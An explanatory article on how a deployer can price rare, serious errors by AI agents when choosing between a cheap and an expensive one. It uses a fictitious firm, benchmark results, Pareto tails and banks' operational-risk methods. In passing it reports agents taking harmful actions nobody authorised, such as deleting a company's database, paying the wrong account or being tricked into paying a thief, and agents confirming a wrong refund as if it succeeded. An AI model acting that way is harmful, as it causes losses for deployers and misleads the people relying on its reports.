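# Pricing rare catastrophic agent errors when comparing cheap and expensive deployments

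## The choice between a cheap and an expensive agent

Pricing rare catastrophic agent errors means estimating, in dollars, the likely cost of an AI agent's worst mistakes, so that a buyer can weigh that cost against the agent's price. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, moving money or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. The deployer is the organisation that chooses an agent and puts it to work.

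Deployers can choose among agents that differ widely in price and success rate. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) ran 24 AI models through the same 690 simulated office tasks. The cost per task ranged from $0.003 to $0.355, and completion rates ranged from 31% to 98%. Buyers can easily find prices and success rates, but neither measures how much the deployer stands to lose when an agent does something badly wrong.

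Banks and insurers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. They estimate how often losses happen and how large they are separately, then combine the estimates, as banks did for fraud and system failures under the Basel II capital rules. For the largest losses they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a much shorter record.

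### Ordinary failures and serious errors

The OECD blog post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents as systems that perceive their environment and act on it with a degree of autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. The ability to act matters most for a deployer's accounts. A chatbot can give a wrong answer with no outside effect, whereas an agent may issue a refund, release a payment or change a database, and the software that runs the agent cannot reverse such an action on its own (*Insuring Every Action*, 2026).

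An ordinary failure is a failed attempt that somebody notices and repeats, and that costs only the price of the attempt. For example, an agent that has to match an invoice to a purchase order might return an empty form, which a clerk notices, and the agent tries again. A serious error is an action by the agent that causes a loss beyond the cost of redoing the task. If the agent had paid the invoice into a stranger's account, running the task again would not bring the money back. Some serious errors are far larger, such as the deletion of a software company's entire database in nine seconds, which Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*.

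Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, illustrate the difference with two requests that one assistant might receive in a morning, one to rewrite a meeting note and one to act on a customer's account. If the assistant gets the note wrong, the user fixes a sentence by hand, but if it gets the account request wrong, it may do something that nobody authorised. A single accuracy figure averages the two mistakes together. The deployer also pays for computation on every request, but for failures only with some probability.

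The definition of an ordinary failure assumes that somebody notices it, but some failures are easy to miss. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business workflows, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and graded each run by the final state of the firm's records. Many failed runs ended cleanly, after valid actions that had changed those records. An agent that has refunded the wrong order may well end the conversation by confirming the refund. The wrong entry then stays until somebody finds it, and a failure that looked cheap can become a serious error.

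Some harms have no dollar figure. Abbas and colleagues leave severe clinical errors and disclosures of sensitive personal data out of their total cost and cap their probability instead. They argue that adding a severity score to an amount of money gives a number with no meaningful unit. Dollar pricing suits losses that a firm could record in its accounts, such as misdirected payments, contractual penalties, and the cost of rebuilding data.

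### A firm with two offers

A hypothetical firm needs 100,000 tasks completed a year, such as checking and paying supplier invoices. It can choose between two agents. The cheap one costs $0.18 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. Its cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, or $0.20, so a year's work costs $20,000. The expensive one costs $1.90 an attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, so each success costs $2.00 and a year's work costs $200,000. Choosing the cheap agent saves the firm $180,000 a year.

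The cheap agent also makes one serious error per 10,000 completed tasks, and the expensive agent makes one per 100,000. Each serious error costs the firm at least $10,000.

| | Cheap agent | Expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.18 | $1.90 |
| Success rate | 90% | 95% |
| Cost per success | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Cost of 100,000 successes | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Serious errors a year, on average | 10 | 1 |
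| Smallest loss from a serious error | $10,000 | $10,000 |

All these figures are fictitious. Real ones for the last two rows would be hard to find, because systematic claim histories for agents do not yet exist. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover agents, also assumes loss sizes for this reason. It uses them to test which conclusions hold under stated assumptions, not to set final insurance rates. The firm and its two offers serve the same purpose here. The tenfold price gap, at least, is not unusual, since the most expensive model in Styles and Miller's test cost over a hundred times as much per task as the cheapest.

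Frequency is the number of serious errors in a period. Its expected value per year, λ (lambda), is 10 for the cheap agent and 1 for the expensive one. Severity is the dollar loss from one serious error. Frequency and severity are both random. With a λ of 1, the firm will have no serious errors in some years and two or three in others, and it cannot know beforehand whether the next error will cost $10,000 or $10 million.

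### Why the success rate misses the gap

The success rates of 90% and 95% don't reflect the tenfold gap in serious errors. To complete 100,000 tasks, the cheap agent needs about 111,100 attempts and fails 11,100 of them, while the expensive agent needs about 105,300 and fails 5,300. The cheap agent fails about twice as often, and the cost per success already includes those extra attempts. Its ten serious errors make up less than 0.01% of its attempts. If the cheap agent made one serious error a year and the expensive agent ten, the success rates would still be 90% and 95%.

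A trial before purchase would not help much either. A trial of 1,000 completed tasks per agent would clearly show the difference between 90% and 95%. But if every task carries the same independent chance of a serious error, there is about a nine in ten chance that neither agent would make one during the trial.

In real tests, agents that complete more tasks also do less harm, to some degree. Styles and Miller sort each model's tasks into correct, failed but harmless, and harmful, meaning the model took a wrong action such as emailing the wrong person. Mistral Small 4 completed 38% of the tasks and did harm in 44%. Claude Fable 5, the best performer, completed 97.7% and did harm in 1.9%. They conclude that capability and safety go together on their benchmark, which is true across the whole range of models.

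Success rate is a much weaker guide to harm when models have similar success rates. GPT-5.1 and Mistral Medium 3.5 completed 60.0% and 61.4% of the tasks, but GPT-5.1 did harm in 18.1% and Mistral Medium 3.5 in 30.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 completed 88.3% and 88.0%, and Kimi had the lower harm rate (6.8% against 8.8%) at about a fifth of the cost. That difference in harm is about 14 tasks and could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the cheap agent always errs more. The firm's cheap offer has the higher error rate only by assumption.

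Claude Fable 5, the strongest model, failed 2.3% of its tasks, and 1.9% of all its tasks ended in harm, so roughly four out of five of its failures were harmful. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the least successful model, the share was a little over half. This is hard to reconcile with Styles and Miller's closing remark that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Better models did less harm in total, but their failures were no more likely to be harmless.

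Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to mean success rates on similar grounds, because these rates do not distinguish a harmless formatting slip from the deletion of files. They score how often an agent violates a constraint separately from how bad the violation is, then multiply the two. They keep the product out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would otherwise get a respectable score. However, their scale for harm stops at 1.0, so a $100,000 loss and a $10 million loss could both get the top score. For a firm weighing a saving of $180,000, the choice depends mostly on the difference between those losses.

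### How large a serious error can be

The severity of errors can be described with a distribution, its mean and its quantiles. A distribution gives the values a random quantity can take and how probable they are. The mean is the long-run average, with each possible value weighted by its probability. A quantile is the value that a stated share of outcomes do not exceed, so 99 errors in 100 cost no more than the 99% quantile. The 50% quantile is the median, which can be very different from the mean. If nine of ten errors cost $10,000 each and the other costs $910,000, the median is $10,000 and the mean is $100,000.

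In the firm's case severity follows a Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto first used to describe the distribution of wealth and which actuaries use for large liability claims. With a minimum loss of $10,000, the probability that a serious error costs more than x dollars is

P(loss > x) = (10,000 / x)^α, for any x of 10,000 or more.

The number α is the tail exponent. Each time x grows tenfold, the probability of exceeding it falls by a factor of 10^α, whether x goes from $10,000 to $100,000 or from $1 million to $10 million. In a bell curve, the probability falls by a larger factor with each further step, so very large values soon become practically impossible. When α is small, huge losses become rarer only slowly as their size increases, which statisticians call a heavy tail.

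| Tail exponent α | Chance that an error costs over $100,000 | Over $1 million | Over $10 million | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | $15,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | $30,000 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 2,000 | $110,000 |

The mean in the last column is the minimum loss plus the area under the exceedance curve beyond it. That area is 10,000 / (α − 1), so the mean is 10,000 × α / (α − 1). As α falls towards 1, the mean grows without limit, and at 1 or below it is infinite. The average of the recorded losses then never settles, however many errors the firm records, because a new loss large enough to raise it again eventually arrives.

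The median is about $14,000 when α is 2 and about $19,000 when α is 1.1, so a manager who looked at typical errors would see little difference between the two cases. But the 99% quantile is $100,000 when α is 2 and about $660,000 when α is 1.1.

Nobody knows whether agents' losses follow a Pareto distribution. One reason to allow for a heavy tail is that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an insurance market for agents, warns that improbable, severe events could dominate the expected loss if developers and deployers make little effort to control the worst risks. The example also simplifies by giving both agents the same severity distribution. A firm might well trust a more reliable agent with larger payments, and then its rarer errors would also be larger.

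The cheap agent makes, on average, nine more serious errors a year than the expensive one. If all nine cost the minimum, they would total $90,000, half of the saving. Most will cost somewhat more than that, and occasionally one will cost vastly more. With α at 1.5, the firm could expect a loss above $1 million about once in 100 years from the cheap agent and once in 1,000 years from the expensive one. With α at 1.1, the intervals shrink to about 16 years and 160 years. The firm doesn't know α, but it has to decide whether a guaranteed saving of $180,000 a year is worth an average of nine extra errors a year of unknown size.

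## Cost per success and the price of an error

The firm in the example pays $0.20 for each task that the cheap agent completes and $2.00 for each that the expensive agent completes. Both figures follow from a simple model of retrying. Suppose that an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and that the firm repeats a failed task until it succeeds. The firm always pays for the first attempt. It pays for a second with probability 1 − p, for a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

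1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p,

so the expected cost of one success is c/p. This holds only if every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, however many have already failed. The sum also leaves out the cost of checking results and any damage that a failed attempt does.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, derived the same ratio from the economic theory of production, treating a model as the producer and a correct answer as the unit of output. They calculate the ratio for each problem and compare it with the cost of hiring a human expert, for example $2.06 for a six-minute customer-service request. If a model never solves a problem, its cost per success on that problem is infinite, so the human is the better choice.

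Cost per success is useful for comparing a cheap, weaker agent with an expensive, stronger one when failures do no harm. The agent benchmark *Claw-Eval* (2026) includes a strict pass rate that counts a task only if the agent solves it in all three trials. GPT 5.4 passed 60.2% of the tasks at $0.54 a run, and GLM 5 Turbo passed 57.1% at $0.11. Pass rates alone favor GPT 5.4, but with all three trials included, each task it solved reliably cost $2.69, compared with $0.58 for GLM 5 Turbo.

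But the ratio can also favour a useless agent. Erol and colleagues had a small model guess at random on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. The guesser cost $0.00021 per correct answer, compared with $8.07 for the best model that tried to answer, with a human expert taking over where the model was worse value. The guesser looks cheap because the calculation assumes that every answer can be checked perfectly for free, and a user who could do that would hardly need the model. Among other remedies, Erol and colleagues suggest charging an explicit penalty for each failed attempt.

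### Why retries cost more than the ratio predicts

If every attempt had the same chance of success, the cost per success would stay at c/p however often a deployer retried. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, checked this against recorded runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that had attempted each of 500 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark four times. Huang replayed the attempts in different orders, stopping each time at the first success or at a cap. Every attempt had started without information about earlier failures.

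Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the average cost per completion from about $0.70 to $1.32. The later completions cost more than this average, at about $3.02 for each one added by the second attempt, $6.96 for each one added by the third, and $10.14 for each one added by the fourth.

Retrying failed tasks can raise the cost per completion because tasks differ in difficulty and the easy ones drop out first. In Huang's illustration, each attempt costs c, half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. The first attempt completes half of all tasks, at 2c per completion. Nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, so a second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time. Two attempts together complete 59% of the tasks for an average of 1.5c per task, or about 2.5c per completion. If every task had a 50% chance instead,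 two attempts would complete 75% for the same 1.5c, and the cost per completion would stay at 2c. Huang proves that, when attempts are independent and equal in cost, retrying never lowers the cost per completion and leaves it unchanged only if all tasks are equally hard.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, had already objected to cost-of-pass on similar grounds, because asking a model the same question again does not reliably produce a correct answer. Their objection is sound against a ratio of averages, such as the firm's $0.18 divided by 90%, but weaker against Erol and colleagues' version, which uses a separate success rate for each problem.

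Uneven difficulty matters more on long tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 technical tasks. The cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4, which solved 15 tasks, to $838 for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 37. Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. Another $19 would not have bought a solution to any of the 62 tasks that Hunyuan hy4 failed.

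For the firm, the correction is modest. In the worst case, the cheap agent would fail the same 10% of invoices every time and the expensive agent the same 5%, so retrying would not help. If a clerk handled the leftovers at $2.06 each, the cheap agent's year would cost about $38,600 and the expensive agent's about $200,300. The saving would shrink from $180,000 to about $162,000. The example keeps the simpler assumption of equally hard tasks because a single serious error could cost more than that reduction.

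### A fixed price for every error

Zellinger and Thomson add a charge for the damage that errors do. In their framework, one query to a model costs the deployer

C + v_L × L + v_E × E + v_A × A.

C is the dollar cost of running the model and L is the time it takes. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the model declines to answer and 0 otherwise. The deployer sets the three prices v. The price of an error, v_E, is the amount the deployer would pay to avoid one error, and the formula applies the same v_E to every error, regardless of its actual cost.

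Leaving aside time and refusals, the average cost of a query is the running cost plus the error rate times v_E. Two models therefore cost the same when

v_E = difference in running cost / difference in error rate.

When an error costs more than this break-even price, the more accurate model is the better buy. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models a provider that incurs a penalty each time a customer abandons a task. That model gives the same ratio if every customer gives up after one failure.

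The difficulty is to find v_E. Zellinger and Thomson show how with medical diagnosis, where they multiply the average cost of a malpractice suit by the probability that a diagnostic error leads to one. They put the cost of a suit at $500,000. To get the probability, they estimate that two thirds of suits stem from a genuine error, that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a suit, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. Bayes' theorem then gives

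(2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1/1,500,

and $500,000 / 1,500 is $333. Their text nevertheless puts the price at about $1,000, and later they use a range of $100 to $1,000.

The inputs are a bigger problem than this discrepancy. The calculation counts only the doctor's liability, so an error that injures a patient who never sues is assigned no cost. The $333 is also an average. On these estimates, one error in 1,500 costs the doctor half a million dollars and the rest cost nothing.

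Zellinger and Thomson then asked how high the price of an error must be before a better model pays for itself. They tested six models current in 2025 on hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Three, including OpenAI's o3, reasoned at length before answering, and three, including GPT-4.1, did not. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per query but made far fewer errors. According to the paper's summary, they were the better buy once an error cost more than $0.01, but the paper's comparison of the two groups' averages puts the threshold at $0.20.

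Zellinger and Thomson also tested cascades, which send each query to a small model first and pass it to a large one if the small one is unsure. The large model alone usually did better once an error cost more than $0.10. One cascade still outperformed it at $10,000 per error, because the cascade's small model was unusually good at detecting its own errors. They conclude that a deployer automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, since the cost of errors is likely to far exceed the cost of running it.

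Tests on later models only partly support this advice. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found that the best two-model cascades from a pool of eight models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than a single model across five benchmarks. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied how much reasoning each of eight models did. Starting at the lowest setting and moving up only after a check found a failure solved at least as many tasks as the top setting, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. This policy depends on catching the failure before it does damage, which is possible when a coding agent fails a software test but not when an agent has already sent a payment to a stranger's account.

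Zellinger and Thomson also had much lower running costs in mind when they gave this advice. Their queries cost between $0.01 and $0.10, whereas GPT-6 Astra's runs on the three-hour technical tasks averaged $397 each. At $397 a run, the running cost is no longer negligible compared with the cost of an ordinary mistake.

A fixed price for errors can also determine when a model should leave a task to a person. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) sets the cost of sending a support ticket to the wrong team at 5 and the cost of passing it to a human at 1. A model should then route a ticket only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, because a 20% chance of an error has an expected cost of 1. Under this rule, seven of eight combinations of model and prompt routed none of 1,000 tickets, and the eighth routed 19, all correctly.

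### Net value instead of a ratio

Abbas and colleagues let the price vary with the kind of failure. In their framework, the expected cost of a request is

C_infer + C_retry + C_review + Σ p_k × L_k,

where the first three terms are the costs of running the model, repeating failed attempts and having people check the results. For each kind of failure k that has a dollar price, p_k is its probability and L_k the damage it does. Abbas and colleagues subtract this total from U, the average value of the work that the system completes correctly. The result is its risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, or RADE. If U is not in dollars, a conversion factor puts the cost into the same units.

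A failure lowers the score through both the missing work and the damage. L_k excludes the value of the missing work so that no loss is counted twice. Before comparing net values, the deployer rejects every system that exceeds a cap on the probability of a harm with no dollar price, so no saving can compensate for a breach. The deployer may also cap the probability of a harm that does have a price.

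Abbas and colleagues reject ratios of value to cost because a system can score well on them by doing very little very cheaply. In their example, each correct completion is worth $1, and failures do no damage.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 90% |
| Cost per request | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| Value divided by cost | 20 | 9 |
| Cost per success | $0.05 | $0.11 |
| Value minus cost | $0.19 | $0.80 |

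System 1 does better on both ratios, but it leaves 80 of every 100 requests undone and earns the operator about a quarter as much as System 2. A ratio also depends on where zero is set on the value scale. If every request were worth $0.15 less, for instance because each one takes up a customer's time, the ratios would become 5 for System 1 and 7.5 for System 2, so System 2 would do better. The difference between their net values would still be $0.61.

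This argument is strongest when a failed request stays failed. If System 1 could retry each request until it succeeded, with a 20% chance each time, it would complete all of them at $0.05 each and earn $0.95 per request. System 2 would earn $0.89, so choosing by cost per success would have been correct. Huang's results suggest that real tasks lie in between, because retries recover some of the failures at a rising cost. Abbas and colleagues still recommend reporting the cost per correct answer alongside the completion rate, or comparing it only among systems that complete a stated minimum.

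### The break-even price of a serious error

In the firm's case both agents complete the same 100,000 tasks, so the value of the work cancels out and only the costs differ. If a serious error costs s dollars on average, a year with the cheap agent costs $20,000 + 10s and a year with the expensive agent costs $200,000 + s. The two are equal when 9s = $180,000, which gives

s = $180,000 / 9 = $20,000.

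At this price, each completed task costs $2.20 with either agent. The cheap agent costs $0.20 to run and $2.00 in serious errors, and these amounts are reversed for the expensive agent.

| Average loss per serious error | Pareto tail exponent α with this average | Year with the cheap agent | Year with the expensive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 3 | $170,000 | $215,000 |
| $20,000 | 2 | $220,000 | $220,000 |
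| $30,000 | 1.5 | $320,000 | $230,000 |
| $110,000 | 1.1 | $1,120,000 | $310,000 |

The firm only needs to know whether the average loss is above or below $20,000. At an average of $15,000, the cheap agent saves the firm $45,000 a year, but at $110,000 it costs the firm $810,000 a year more.

The expensive agent costs $1.80 more per completed task and prevents 0.00009 serious errors, so the break-even price of a serious error is $1.80 / 0.00009, or $20,000. This is much higher than Zellinger and Thomson's thresholds of $0.01 and $0.10 because the firm's agents differ so little in how often they make serious errors. On the MATH problems, spending a few more cents greatly reduced errors. The advice to use the most powerful model therefore can't be applied to agents without estimating how many serious errors the extra money prevents.

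The break-even price also depends on which errors it covers. If the firm never retried and assigned one price to every failed invoice, the break-even would be $1.72 / 0.05, or $34.40. That is a plausible cost for a clerk to sort out an unpaid invoice, but it doesn't reflect the cost of a payment to the wrong account. Pricing every failure at $34.40 would also hide the tenfold gap in serious errors.

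The $20,000 break-even price is only as accurate as the count of extra errors. If the cheap agent made 19 serious errors a year instead of 10, the price would fall to $10,000, the smallest possible loss, and the expensive agent would always be cheaper on average. If the cheap agent made four, the price would rise to $60,000.

### What one price cannot tell apart

A single price per error works well when errors cost roughly the same, or when the deployer knows the average cost and can absorb the variation around it. It works poorly when one model's errors tend to fall on costlier tasks than another's. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own cost of a wrong answer, derived by having AI judges pick the most and least harmful mistakes from groups of four. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 61.7%.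 But Gemini scored 0.82 on the benchmark's cost-weighted scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in subjects with low-cost mistakes but lost more in subjects with high-cost ones. Part of Gemini's lead came instead from declining far more of the questions that had no proper answer (91.9% against 62.4%).

A deployer could deal with this by pricing each agent's errors at their own average cost. But two agents with the same error rate and average loss can still carry very different risks. Suppose two other agents, one steady and one erratic, each make ten serious errors a year. Every error by the steady agent costs $20,000. The erratic agent's errors cost $10,000 in 499 cases out of 500 and $5.01 million in the other.

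| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors a year, on average | 10 | 10 |
| Average loss per error | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Average yearly loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss in a year with ten errors and no large one | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss in a year with ten errors, one of them large | does not occur | $5.1 million |
| Years between large errors, on average | – | 50 |

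At $20,000 an error, the firm would count $200,000 a year in error costs against each agent and rank them as equal. If it had $2 million in reserves, it could cover the steady agent's errors indefinitely, but the erratic agent would bankrupt it about once in 50 years.

Zellinger and Thomson treat an uncertain price as a random quantity and average over it. This does not separate the two agents, because a given agent's expected cost depends only on the average price. Splitting the erratic agent's errors into a cheap class and an expensive class, as RADE permits, also leaves the average at $20,000 per error. However, RADE's limits on probability can separate the agents. The erratic agent makes a $5.01 million error about once in 5 million tasks, so a limit of one in 10 million would exclude it. The firm could not check such a limit from its own experience, because it completes only 100,000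 tasks a year.

Erol and colleagues acknowledge that two strategies with the same expected cost can carry different risks, and they suggest adding a measure of variance or replacing the average with a median or a worst case. The median would make the comparison worse here because it favors the erratic agent, at $10,000 against $20,000 for the steady one. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of how researchers measure what agents cost and achieve, lists risk separately from computing resources and money. Liu and Li point out that an agent can delete data with very few tokens (the units of text providers bill for) and do disproportionate harm. Insurers, by contrast, put a dollar figure on such risk by charging more than the average loss when losses vary widely.

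Even the average is hard to learn from experience. Over ten years and about 100 serious errors, the erratic agent has an 82% chance of making no large ones. The firm's records would then show an average loss of $10,000, half the break-even price. If the cheap agent in the original comparison had this pattern of losses, the firm would conclude from these records that the agent saved $90,000 a year, when the true average saving was zero. With a heavy tail, the firm's estimate could be much further off.

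## Frequency, severity and the yearly loss

A single price per error doesn't distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one, because it reflects only the average loss. Banks had the same problem with fraud, misdirected payments and computer failures, where a few events could cost more than thousands of small ones, so many of them estimated a distribution of the total loss in a year. A firm choosing between two agents can do the same for each.

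### Agent errors as operational risk

Banks call such losses operational risk. The term spread after 1995, when a rogue trader brought down Barings, a British bank, with bets hidden from management. Bankers at first defined operational risk only as any risk that was neither market risk nor credit risk (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016, *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*).

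The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, later defined operational risk by its causes. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* describes this as the risk of loss from processes, people or systems that fail or fall short, or from outside events. The definition includes fines and legal settlements but excludes damage to reputation and losses from bad strategy.

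Agent errors fit this definition well. The Committee's list of loss types includes "Model / system misoperation", grouped with data-entry errors and missed deadlines. If the cheap agent paid an invoice into the wrong account, the loss would belong in that group, but if a thief tricked the agent into paying him, it would count as external fraud. Business lost because customers left after a database was deleted would fall outside the definition, so a firm that wants to count it has to add it separately.

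### The yearly loss as a random sum

Banks call their method of combining frequency and severity the loss distribution approach. If N is the number of serious errors in a year and X₁, X₂ and so on are their severities, the yearly loss is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N,

and S is zero in a year without errors. In *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007) state the usual assumptions: the severities are independent of one another, and they are independent of the count.

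Modellers often give the count a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. The probability of exactly n errors in a year is then

P(N = n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

With a λ of 10, the cheap agent makes exactly 10 serious errors in about one of every eight years, and more than 15 in about one of every 20.

The average yearly loss is λ, the average number of errors per year, times the average severity. The standard deviation measures how far a typical year lies from that average. For Poisson counts, it is the square root of the product of λ and the average squared severity. Squaring gives large losses far more weight than they have in the average. The firm needs the whole distribution of yearly losses to find the probability of a loss above some amount, because the average and standard deviation don't determine that probability.

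Combining the distributions takes an operation called convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. Suppose that an error costs either $10,000 or $30,000 with equal probability. Two errors can total $40,000 in two ways, cheap then expensive or expensive then cheap, and each way has a probability of one in four, so the total has a probability of one in two. In general,

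P(X₁ + X₂ = s) = Σ P(X₁ = x) × P(X₂ = s − x),

with the sum running over every possible x. Convolving the result with the severity distribution again gives the total for three errors, and so on. If Fₙ(s) is the probability that n errors together cost at most s, the distribution of the yearly loss is the average of these results, weighted by how likely each count is:

P(S ≤ s) = Σ P(N = n) × Fₙ(s), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

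For the severity distributions that banks normally use, this sum has no exact formula, as *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes. The easiest way round the difficulty is Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the algebra with a large number of random draws. *Conduct Risk* (2017), a paper on modelling bank losses, sets out the procedure and credits it to Frachot and colleagues:

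1. Estimate λ by dividing the number of recorded errors by the number of years, and fit a severity distribution to the recorded losses.
2. Draw a random count from the Poisson distribution with mean λ. This is the number of errors in one simulated year.
3. Draw that many losses from the severity distribution.
4. Add them to get the loss for the simulated year.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, sort the yearly losses by size, and read off the 99.9% quantile.

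Bankers call this last figure the value at risk at the 99.9% level, which is the smallest amount that the yearly loss has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding. In a million simulated years, about 1,000 have losses above it, which is enough to estimate it well. In 10,000 simulated years, only about ten do, and another run could easily have six or 14, so with widely spread losses the estimate would change noticeably from run to run.

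For this reason *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) calls simulation robust but slow, and describes two faster methods. Panjer recursion first rounds every loss to a whole number of units, say of $10,000. If f_j is the probability that an error costs j units, no error costs zero, and the count is Poisson, then the probabilities g_k that the year costs k units are

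g₀ = e^(−λ) and g_k = (λ/k) × Σ j × f_j × g_(k−j), for j from 1 to k.

One method calculates each probability from the ones before it, without random draws. The other uses the Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication, and then transforms the result back. It works on a finite range of losses, and the probability of any loss above the top of the range reappears at the bottom. Modellers can correct for this, and need to when very large losses are possible.

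All three methods give the right answer only for the λ and severity distribution the user supplies, and running more simulations does not reduce uncertainty about those inputs. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* treats both as known but warns that uncertainty about them can matter a great deal for rare, large losses.

### Ten errors at $20,000 each

If every serious error costs exactly $20,000, the break-even price, the firm needs no simulation, because the yearly loss is the number of errors times $20,000. The cheap agent makes more than 20 errors in 0.16% of years and more than 21 in 0.07%, so the 99.9% quantile is 21 errors. Its value at risk is therefore $420,000, compared with an average loss of $200,000. For the expensive agent, the quantile is five errors, or $100,000, compared with an average loss of $20,000.

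| | Cheap agent | Expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Average yearly loss | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Average total cost | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Yearly loss at the 99.9% level | $420,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost at the 99.9% level | $440,000 | $300,000 |

The two agents cost the same on average, but in a very bad year the cheap one costs $140,000 more, even though no single error is large. A firm that could easily find another $140,000 once in a thousand years might reasonably ignore the difference.

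It could not ignore the difference between the steady agent and the erratic one, with its rare $5.01 million errors.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Standard deviation | $63,000 | $709,000 |
| Yearly loss at the 95% level | $300,000 | $160,000 |
| Yearly loss at the 99.9% level | $420,000 | $5.17 million |

The erratic agent looks safer at the 95% level but twelve times as dangerous at the 99.9% level. It makes a $5.01 million error in only about 2% of years, so the 95% level leaves those errors out. A firm that reports a single quantile should therefore choose the level before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick the level that favours the preferred agent.

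These losses have a known maximum. If severity follows a Pareto distribution, a high quantile of the yearly loss depends mainly on the largest single error and becomes much harder to estimate.

### When the average is enough

The full distribution sometimes adds little. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies the method to AI subscriptions that charge a fixed price and cap each customer's usage. The seller resembles an insurer because it collects a steady premium and pays for whatever each customer uses. Gomes simulated 10,000 subscribers who each paid $50 a week and could use up to $1,000 of computing. The average subscriber used $30 of computing, so a simple calculation gives revenue of $500,000, costs of $300,000 and a margin of $200,000.

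Gomes then drew each subscriber's usage at random 2,000 times, with the same average. In the worst 1% of weeks, the average margin was about $195,000 if usage varied mildly and about $189,000 if it varied widely, with a few subscribers using far more than the rest. These margins were only 2% to 6% below the simple estimate.

Gomes attributes this to the usage cap and to pooling, in which independent ups and downs across many customers tend to cancel out. Pooling probably explains nearly all of it. With the more variable usage, one subscriber's weekly cost has a standard deviation of about $39 before any cap, so the total for 10,000 independent subscribers has a standard deviation of about $3,900. That would put the worst 1% of weeks about $10,500 above the average even without a cap, compared with the roughly $11,300 Gomes found with the cap.

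The firm averages ten errors a year, while the seller can pool losses over more than 100,000 paid requests a week. Even if every error costs exactly $20,000, the worst 1% of the cheap agent's years average about $387,000, which is 93% above the mean. In Gomes's more variable case, that excess is 4%. Working with the average is justified for many small, independent losses, but not for ten serious errors a year.

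### Why regulators withdrew the banks' own models

Bank regulators first encouraged the method and then abandoned it. Basel II, the rules the Basel Committee published in 2004, was the first to make banks hold capital against operational risk, meaning enough shareholders' money to absorb the losses. A bank could set aside 15% of its average gross income, or 12% to 18% depending on the line of business. With its supervisor's approval, it could instead calculate the amount with its own model.

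The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, the rules for such models, let banks choose their own technique. A bank had to show that its estimate met a standard comparable to a 99.9% confidence level over one year. It also had to combine at least five years of its own loss records with other banks' losses, experts' scenarios and an assessment of its controls. Peters and colleagues report that the loss distribution approach became the most widely used technique. A bank could apply it separately to as many as 56 categories, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven types of loss.

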